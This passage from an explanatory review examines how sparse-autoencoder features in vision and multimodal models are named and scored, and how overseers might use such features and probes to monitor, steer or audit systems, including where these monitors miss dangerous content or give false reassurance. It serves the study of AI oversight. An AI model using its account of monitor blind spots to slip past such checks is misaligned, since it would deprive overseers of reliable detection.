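4. Give Gemma that sentence and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. It predicts the feature's strength in each of the 160 cells.
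5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the feature's simulation score.

For one feature, Gemma's explanation was green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. The simulation score was 0.76, even though Gemma often predicted 8 or 9 where the actual strength was 5. The score is a correlation, so it measures only whether the predicted and actual strengths rise and fall together.

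Gemma receives LLaVA's captions instead of the images, so its explanations can include only what the captions contain. Chiaburu and colleagues prompted LLaVA to describe texture, shapes and colors, and the explanations reflect this. Participants in their user study described one feature with phrases such as "tree branches", while Gemma's explanation described the rough texture, knots and twists of branches. LLaVA's captions are also repetitive. Those for different patches of plumage mention a mix of colors and an intricate pattern, so a feature that distinguishes barred feathers from spotted ones might appear random from the captions. The researchers found that the most common words in the explanations were mostly generic, and they acknowledge that a low score may result from the captions or Gemma rather than the feature.

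The choice of language model also changes the score. For the same SAE, the average ranged from 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma to 0.35 with a version six times as large. When the researchers shuffled the captions among the patches, the average fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The captions therefore carry information about where features fire, but this control can't show whether the explanations are specific enough.

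### A user study with two features

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared Gemma with 16 people, using one feature for branches and one for water. The participants saw the images themselves, with the feature's strength marked on the grid as low, medium or high. They described each feature and then predicted its strength in the cells of ten more images.

For each image, the researchers calculated separately how well Gemma's predictions and people's predictions matched the actual strengths. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images. The feature didn't fire on the other six, so no correlation could be calculated for them. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to strong.

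A positive correlation here means that images difficult for Gemma tended to be difficult for people too. But the simulation score is meant to separate legible features from illegible ones, and two features are too few to test whether it does, particularly since most participants identified both. Gemma also predicted the strengths better than people did, with average scores of 0.66 and 0.88 compared with 0.51 and 0.63, so a high simulation score may overstate how well a person could use the same explanation.

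### Scoring a feature without naming it

The monosemanticity score avoids words altogether. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed it to measure how similar a feature's activating images are to one another. A second encoder acts as the judge: *s*<sub>nm</sub> is the cosine similarity between its vectors for images *n* and *m*. The feature's strengths *a*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, determine how much each pair counts. For *N* images, the paper gives the score as

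$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n}\sum_{m\neq n} a_n\, a_m\, s_{nm}.$$

The stated divisor can't have produced the published scores. A feature that fires on 1% of the images gives weight to about one pair in 10,000, so its score could hardly exceed 0.0001. Yet the paper reports scores up to 1.00. These scores make sense if the researchers divided by the total weight, Σ*a*<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>m</sub>, which gives an ordinary weighted average.

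Suppose a feature fires at full strength on two parrot images whose similarity is 0.8. Its score, the weighted average of the similarities, is 0.8. If the feature also fires at half strength on an image of a ruler, whose similarity to each parrot image is 0.1, the two new pairs each get a weight of 0.5, and the score drops to (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45. A feature that fires only on two copies of the same photograph would get a perfect score, although it would hardly represent a category. This may be why the highest scores reached 1.00 in the largest dictionaries.

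To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of features, from 71 people in total. The majority chose the higher-scoring feature 79% of the time. When the scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was about 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It exceeded 90% for the largest differences. The score is therefore a reasonable substitute for asking people whether two sets of top images differ clearly in consistency. The study didn't cover what the images had in common or what else activates the features.

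The choice of judge has a large effect on the scale of the scores. CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model, because the smaller model gives even unrelated photographs fairly similar vectors. A score of 0.5 would therefore be very high with DINOv2 but unremarkable with the smaller CLIP model. Scores also depend on the kind of similarity the judge measures. The "Brazil" feature in CLIP fires on a flag, a city and a pavement pattern, which look nothing alike, so DINOv2 might well give it a low score even though people can see the connection.

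### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the simulation score, the monosemanticity score and five other standard metrics for 27 SAEs, covering three SAE types, three encoders and three image collections. The other metrics were:

- how well the SAE reconstructs the encoder's vectors
- what share of the features is active
- how far the dictionary's directions are from real patch vectors
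- how similar the two most similar directions are
- how many pairs of features ever fire on the same image.

Of the 21 pairs among the seven metrics, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative. The monosemanticity and simulation scores did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with any other metric. Two of the three strong correlations contradicted the theory behind SAEs. For example, sparser dictionaries tended to contain near-duplicate directions, when in theory their directions should be more distinct.

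Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers calculated the monosemanticity score. They used the formula as printed, which gives lower scores to features that fire on fewer images, however similar those images are. Their results fit this pattern for every combination of encoder and image collection. The score was highest for the SAE type with about half its features active, lower for the type with a fifth active, and lowest for the type with under 1% active.

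Each encoder also had a different judge. The supervised ViT's features, judged by SigLIP, always scored highest, and SigLIP's features, judged by DINOv2, always scored lowest. Pach and colleagues found that changing the judge alone can move scores from 0.01 to 0.48, so this ranking may reflect the judges more than the features.

The same problem affects another of their comparisons. DINOv2's original neurons scored slightly higher than the SAE features on monosemanticity (0.060 compared with 0.050) but lower on simulation (0.28 compared with 0.35). The neurons are active on most images, so the printed formula gives them an advantage.

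The TopK SAEs are also unusual in keeping 20% of their 12,288 features active for each patch, or about 2,460, whereas Colin and colleagues kept 38. The TopK SAEs had the lowest simulation scores, but this result may not hold for sparser ones.

The study gives good reason not to substitute one metric for another, but it is weaker evidence that the monosemanticity and simulation scores measure unrelated things. A better test would use one judge, divide by the total weight, and compare the scores feature by feature instead of averaging them over each SAE.

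### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Even a score that agrees with people can prefer the wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A feature fires on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". The table scores four possible labels by precision, recall and IoU, the overlap measure from Network Dissection. (The paper uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round.)

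| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of precision, recall and IoU, only IoU distinguishes the correct label, "pet", from both "animal", which is too broad, and "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Precision alone can't rule out "animal", and recall alone can't rule out "dog" or "cat".

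The researchers turned this idea into two sanity checks. The first takes a label that fits a unit and randomly deletes half of the marks that record where the concept is present. The second adds false marks at random until there are twice as many. Both changes make the label worse, so a sound metric should give it a lower score. Of 18 metrics, only five passed both checks: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

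Pearson correlation passed the test only on a representative sample, where adding false marks lowered the score for 99.9% of units. When half of the sample came from the strongest activations and half was random, the score fell for only 60%. The simulation score for vision uses this second kind of sample.

Suppose a feature fires on every dog and nothing else, in a collection where 2% of the images show dogs and 8% show other animals. Across the whole collection, the label "dog" has a correlation of 1 with the feature, while "animal" has a correlation of only 0.43. But in about 59% of tests with five top images and five random ones, none of the random images will show an animal, so both labels will predict the feature perfectly.

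The problem may be smaller for the vision score because it compares cells within each image. If a feature fires only on beaks, the explanation "bird" will wrongly predict high strengths for the wings. But random images would still rarely include the near misses that reveal an overly broad label. For example, if a feature labeled "animal" responds only to furry animals, an image of a fish would reveal the error.

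These checks can rule out unreliable metrics, but they don't remove the labeler's influence. A person or a model still has to label which images show a "pet", and if a model does this, its concept of a pet becomes the standard.

### Showing the labeler what the feature ignores

Near misses can also help earlier, when a model proposes the name. If cats often sit in cartons, the top images for a carton feature may be full of cats, and a labeler will probably call the feature "cat". Bouanani and colleagues therefore pair each top image with the image most similar to it, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the feature less than average. For the carton feature, these contrasting images might show cats without cartons.

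A multimodal model can compare both sets and describe what appears only in the first. In a test with three proposed labels for each of 200 SAE features, using the contrasting images increased the number of different labels from 390 to 529. The new labels also generally predicted the features' activations better.

The researchers apply the same idea to CLIP's vectors when choosing from a list. If *p* is the vector for a top image and *q* is the vector for its contrasting image, both of length 1, they calculate

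$$v = p - \gamma\,(p\cdot q)\,q,$$

where γ sets how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose the first entry of each vector stands for cartons and the second for cats. A cat in a carton has *p* = (0.6, 0.8), so the closest word is "cat". The contrasting image shows only a cat, *q* = (0, 1). With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and the closest word is now "carton".

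The subtraction can also remove the right answer. One feature responded to elephants, and its contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what the two sets of images shared removed most of the animal content, so the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With half subtraction (γ = 0.5), it chose "African elephant". The same problem arose with photographs of skin lesions, where the top and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96. When the list of candidate labels contained only eight diagnoses, full subtraction gave worse labels than no subtraction. Half subtraction gave the best labels of all after the researchers added candidates from GPT-5.2, which they used because smaller models tended to propose generic, non-medical labels.

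Contrasting images reduce errors caused by things appearing together, but they give CLIP more influence over the result. CLIP selects the contrasting images and, in the list method, also scores the words. In the main experiment, the SAE features also came from a CLIP model of the same kind, so a distinction that CLIP misses could go unnoticed at every stage. The label also depends on what the contrasting images show. For a feature whose top images showed women, the contrasting images mostly showed men, and the resulting labels were "women". Contrasting images of girls might have led to "adults" instead.

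### Testing a name on generated images

Bouanani and colleagues check each label by giving it to an image generator and measuring how strongly the images activate the feature, as a percentage of its maximum activation on real photographs. For one type of SAE, the average was 50% with Dreyer and colleagues' method and 57% with full subtraction. It rose to 62% when the candidate labels also included ones that a multimodal model proposed after seeing the contrasting images.

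Generating new images from a label tests the label without relying on the images that suggested it. One feature's top images nearly all contained spiders, and several methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider". Images generated from those labels activated the feature only weakly, while images generated from "spider web" activated it strongly. This is good evidence against the first labels, and the top images alone could not have provided it.

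Passing the test is less informative. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that tests on generated images favor labels that are too narrow. If a feature responds to all cats, every picture of a black cat will activate it, so "black cat" passes. The pictures also reflect the generator's concepts. A generator that usually adds a spider to its webs would make "spider web" look like a good name for a spider feature. The method therefore reduces the influence of the model that proposed the label but adds the generator's. Also checking labels on ordinary photographs would help catch narrow ones, and removing the spider from some of the generated webs would test whether the feature was responding to the spider. For skin lesions, Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator and couldn't run the test.

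### Similarity models in place of participants

*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) replaces human participants with models such as LPIPS and DreamSim, which were trained to imitate human judgments of how similar two pictures look. It uses no labels, and instead runs an odd-one-out test on the images that most activate a feature. If the model consistently groups the feature's images together, the feature counts as interpretable. A second version of the test estimates how many different concepts a set of features covers.

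A score that uses no word list or captioner can be high even for a feature that no language has a word for, such as the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. But the score then depends on how the similarity model groups images, and people judge what belongs together in more than one way. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared LPIPS with the answers people gave in Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice task. LPIPS matched people reasonably well for the early layers of ResNet-50, which mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, with a score of up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The match was less reliable in the later layers, where features for whole objects are more common and a substitute for human judgment would be most useful.

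## What can an overseer of a multimodal system conclude from a labeled feature?

A multimodal system accepts both images and text. Its overseer may want to use a feature labeled "weapon" to trigger an alarm, or may want to switch the feature off so that the system stops describing weapons. Whether the label is good enough depends on the use. Both uses require access to the model's internal vectors, which developers and some auditors have but ordinary users of a commercial service don't.

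### How an image reaches the language model

LLaVA-1.5 has a typical design. Its CLIP encoder produces 24 × 24 = 576 patch vectors for a 336 × 336 pixel image. A small learned network called the projector converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors and the vectors for the user's question, then writes an answer.

Researchers can train an SAE on the encoder's vectors or on vectors inside the language model, and a label that holds in one place may not hold in the other. An encoder feature shows what information about the image is available, but the language model may not use it. A feature inside the language model is closer to the answer, but it may respond to the question's wording instead of the image.

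### What each use requires

Researchers have proposed using features to monitor images for dangerous content, steer answers by changing feature strengths, and audit what a model has learned. A label must meet different requirements for each use.

| What the overseer needs | Where it matters | Test that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires whenever the thing is present | Monitoring, and audits that conclude something is absent | Recall on annotated images covering many varieties of the thing |
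| It rarely fires otherwise | Monitoring, and steering without side effects | False-alarm rate on many ordinary images, including near misses |
| It does both on unfamiliar images | All three uses | New collections, drawings and edited images |
| It affects the output | Steering, and audits of why a model gives an answer | Changing the feature, with equal changes to random features for comparison |

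An overseer can't establish any of these properties from a feature's top images or from the SAE's reconstruction error or sparsity. A feature can also have one property without another. For example, it can work well for monitoring even if the language model doesn't use it. A feature that reliably steers answers can still miss many images that show the thing in its label.

### When most alarms are false

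Suppose a "weapon" feature fires on 90% of images that show a weapon and on 1% of those that don't. If one image in a thousand shows a weapon, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.083.$$

In a million images, 1,000 of which show weapons, the feature flags 900 of those 1,000 and 9,990 of the others, so only about 8% of the images it flags show weapons. In a test collection where half the images show weapons, the same feature would have a precision of about 99%. Precision and F1 scores from an annotated collection therefore don't apply to a setting where the category is much rarer.

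For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Confirming such a low rate takes a large sample. Even if the feature fires on none of 1,000 ordinary images, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

Having only 8% of alarms be correct may be good enough if people review them, since they would look at only 10,890 images out of a million. It would be much less acceptable if the system blocked every flagged image automatically, because it would block 11 harmless images for each one with a weapon. Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to agree would raise the share of correct alarms to 89%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Detectors that use the same encoder might share mistakes, such as firing on power drills.

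Missed weapons are harder to notice than false alarms. The 100 missed images are spread among 989,110 unflagged ones, so a random check of 1,000 unflagged images has about a 90% chance of finding none of them. To measure recall, the overseer needs a separate collection of weapon images, which will contain only the kinds of weapon that someone thought to include.

### Steering answers through the encoder

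*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests whether encoder features can change what LLaVA-1.5 writes. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP and the projector. They set one feature to a chosen strength in every patch, rebuilt the patch vectors and passed them to the projector. They did not change the language model.

The researchers tested 100 features in two ways. To insert a concept, they raised the feature's strength and gave LLaVA unrelated tasks, such as inventing a holiday. To suppress a concept, they set the strength to a negative value and asked LLaVA to describe images that showed it. They compared the results with those of a common method that steers along the difference between two average vectors.

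| Result | SAE feature | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| It appeared and the answer still followed the prompt | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| It disappeared and unrelated content remained | 52.5% | 33.3% |

Suppressing SAE features does less damage to the rest of the answer, but it is no better at removing the concept itself, which survived in more than a third of cases. Pach and colleagues suggest that suppression could filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model, but it fails too often to be the only safeguard.

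The study also shows that a feature can detect one thing and steer the model's answers towards another. Turning up a "golden retriever" feature could make LLaVA write about any kind of dog. The researchers suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the encoder does. Some other features detected things but had no clear effect on the answers.

Nobody independently checked the feature names. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the concept appeared in the answers, and the user study compared only how alike the top images looked.

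### Carrying labels from language to vision

Language models often have SAEs whose features are already labeled, so reusing those labels for images could save a lot of work. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* presents VISTA, a method for doing this. VISTA trains the projector both to help the language model answer correctly and to produce vectors that the text SAE can reconstruct. A patch that shows a dog should then activate the feature already labeled "dog".

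The researchers tested the labels by taking the three strongest features for an image at each layer and having a language model judge whether at least one label described something visible. VISTA roughly tripled the success rate, and the rate was similar on 500 images in unfamiliar styles. But requiring only one correct label out of three is lenient for monitoring, because the other two could be false alarms.

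With DINOv2 as the encoder and a small Gemma language model, the most active patch fell inside the human-annotated box around the object 93% of the time, compared with 20% for CLIP. These figures include only labels that the language model had already matched to an object in the picture, so they measure how often a correct label is in the right place, not how often labels are correct.

The researchers also edited the patches that showed a chosen object in 100 photographs. With DINOv2, removing the object failed in only 4 cases, but in 49 others the new description included invented details. In one example, removing a cat from a couch led the model to describe a person sitting there. An overseer who suppresses a dangerous object this way might get a false description instead of an incomplete one.

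VISTA changes the projector, so its labels describe the modified system. In ordinary multimodal models, a feature often means different things in text and in images. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on image patches and words inside Qwen2.5-VL, then had AI models separately summarize what activated each feature in images and in text. With an ordinary SAE, the two summaries were consistent for only 29% to 33% of the features that had both, compared with 32% to 37% for an SAE designed to cover connected image regions. For example, one feature responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

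The figure also depends on how strictly researchers define agreement. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) used two models that turn labels into vectors to measure how similar the visual and textual labels were for 249 features in LLaVA-NeXT. They counted 223 features as matching at a minimum similarity of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. The labeling model was also given the accompanying text when it labeled images, and the accompanying image when it labeled text, which may have made the labels more alike. In both studies, AI models wrote the labels and judged their agreement, with no independent human check. A label based on text is therefore a reasonable guess about what a feature responds to in images, but it still has to be tested on images.

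### Concept dictionaries as safeguards

In *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of concepts to prevent unsafe answers. They took 15,661 concepts from WordNet and found matching and non-matching captioned images for each. Each concept's direction is the difference between the language model's average vectors for the two sets. A stronger AI model then rated the concepts as desirable or undesirable.

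The researchers initialized an SAE inside the language model with these directions, then trained it. They classified a trained feature as undesirable if its direction was close to the average of the most undesirable concepts, and used the same method to identify desirable features. When the model answers a request, the safeguard switches off the undesirable features and strengthens the desirable ones.

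The safeguard raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average safety score, as rated by one automatic judge, from 0.65 to 0.98 on one collection of harmful requests and from 0.54 to 0.84 on another. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning about images fell from 54.6% to 52.1%. The safeguard raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that might look risky from 9% to 11%, while a written safety instruction raised it to 22%.

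These results support the safeguard as a whole much more than the names of its features. For example, Luo and colleagues report a feature whose nearest concept is "aggressiveness", but they didn't test whether it fires when an image shows aggression and stays inactive otherwise. They also found that similarly rated concepts tend to lie close together, which is good evidence that the broad division into desirable and undesirable follows the model's own geometry. That division may be all the safeguard needs, but an auditor who wants to know why the model refused a request needs more specific labels.

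### Comparing a model before and after it learned to see

Features can also show how training changed a model. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) started with SAEs for language models that had not yet learned to process images. They continued training each SAE on the multimodal version of its model and looked for features that were active on visual questions and whose directions had changed the most. They kept those that fired more often on a particular task, such as judging where objects are, and still fired when a neutral prompt replaced the original question.

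Removing the chosen spatial features from PaliGemma 2, one at a time, lowered accuracy on the matching spatial questions by an average of 12.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for random features. General question answering barely changed. When features were chosen without first selecting those changed by multimodal training, removing them lowered general accuracy by about 25 points, so that step is important for finding features with specific effects. Removing the original features from an earlier version of the model, before its final instruction training, lowered spatial accuracy by only about 3 points, which suggests that the final training made the model rely on them more.

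Removing the most effective feature in each of six safety categories reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 18 to 28 percentage points, with little effect on harmless requests. Removing some other candidate features made the model produce broken text instead of refusing, and the researchers had to exclude those features afterwards. A lower rate of unsafe answers therefore does not by itself show that removing a feature made the model behave well.

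GPT-4o-mini named each feature from its top examples, the researchers scored the names on held-out examples, and people lightly reviewed them. The removal experiments are stronger evidence, but each feature's spatial test used questions selected from its own top examples, so the results show that the feature matters for those questions, not that it covers every case of "left of" or "behind".

### Reading a danger signal without controlling it

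A feature or probe may detect danger accurately without giving the overseer a way to prevent it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both detection and prevention in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*. They studied harm that depends on the combination of an image and a text, either of which might look harmless alone. They used LlavaGuard, which judges whether images are safe, and the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B.

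Researchers trained probes to sort image-text pairs into harmless, openly harmful and implicitly harmful ones. A probe on LlavaGuard was right 91.3% of the time on randomly selected test pairs, but only 33.4% of the time on pairs from groups missing from its training. A probe on Qwen3.5 still reached 88.2% on missing groups, but it relied mainly on the text. It gave implicit harm an average probability of 0.81 with the image and 0.82 without it. An overseer could have used this probe to monitor images without realizing that it hardly used them.

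To isolate the combination, the researchers calculated

$$r = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{text}} + \mu,$$

where each *h* is the model's vector for that input and μ is the average vector for harmless pairs. Subtracting the separate vectors removes much of what the image or the text contributes alone. A probe on *r* was right 98.4% of the time on LlavaGuard's unfamiliar groups, and its average probability of implicit harm fell from 0.86 to 0.02 without the image. The same method reached only 64.2% on Qwen3.5.

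Park and colleagues then tried to control the signal using SAE features. In LlavaGuard, limiting four to eight features together removed the implicit-harm signal and left harmless inputs almost unaffected. Limiting only one feature, or many more than eight, also disturbed harmless inputs. They found no comparable range for Qwen3.5, even though its danger signal was easy to read.

Even in LlavaGuard, the effect on actual answers was modest. A related edit during text generation reduced unsafe answers from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one AI judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. That edit was weaker than the one that removed the internal signal, and the model may also compensate for a change in a single layer. The researchers selected and tested the features by their effects, so there were no labels to check. For steering, such tests are more useful than a convincing label.

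### Finding shortcuts in an audit

Auditors can use less reliable labels if they treat them as leads to investigate. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes an object-detector feature that fires strongly on hands. The researchers suggest that the detector may sometimes use a hand as a shortcut for recognizing an object. They inferred the label from top examples, without an independent check. The feature could also have little influence on the detector's decisions. Painting out the hand or switching off the feature would test this.

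*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces connections between features in a vision transformer. The method identified "graffiti" as a cue for freight cars and "bird feeder" as a cue for hummingbirds. Earlier research had found the same two shortcuts, which makes these labels more credible. But finding known shortcuts doesn't show how many unknown ones the method would miss.

### Supervised probes as the alternative

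An overseer who already knows what to look for can train a probe on labeled examples instead of using an SAE. Probes outperformed single features on Klotz and colleagues' bird attributes and Mencattini and colleagues' scene classes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found a similar gap when using a language model's features to recognize whether a question can be answered. The best SAE features were right about 80% of the time and probes about 90%. The accuracy of both varied widely on unfamiliar datasets, and a few SAE features matched the probe on one of these datasets.

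Probes need testing after deployment too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied probes for harmful text requests. The probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well after the researchers moved them to later versions of the same model. But an alarm threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. If one harmless prompt in a hundred sounds harmful, these prompts alone would cause about three or four false alarms per thousand harmless prompts.

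A probe is named before training, rather than afterwards like an SAE feature, but the name can still be wrong. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that users are prone to confirmation bias and may be too confident that a probe captures the intended concept. A "weapon" probe trained mostly on photographs of soldiers could respond to uniforms. Unlike an SAE, a probe also can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to name, such as the graffiti on freight cars. An overseer can therefore use an SAE to suggest what to investigate, then monitor it with a probe trained on a broad set of examples.

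### Useful signals and false reassurance

The argument for using imperfect labels is that an overseer needs dependable results more than a perfect match with a human concept. A feature labeled "weapon" that actually responds to metal objects in people's hands could be useful at a building entrance if its error rates there are low enough. The overseer can measure those rates on images from that entrance, choose a threshold, and repeat the measurements when the camera or the model changes. Low error rates would justify this particular use despite the inaccurate label.

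The opposing concern is that legible features make a system seem better understood than it is. People can be confident about descriptions that are wrong, illegible dimensions can matter as much as legible ones, and partly random dictionaries can score well on some tests. An overseer could read a thousand clear labels, find nothing dangerous, and wrongly conclude that the system contains nothing dangerous, because the dictionary had split the relevant concept among several features or left it out.

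Imperfect labels are defensible when a feature fires, because the overseer can look at the image and check whether the label fits. They are much harder to defend when nothing fires. The overseer can investigate by training a linear probe on varied weapon images and testing it on new ones. If the probe detects weapons in images where every feature labeled "weapon" stays inactive, the encoder has information that those features miss. If the probe fails too, that is stronger evidence that the information is absent than the inactive features alone, although the encoder may still hold it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.
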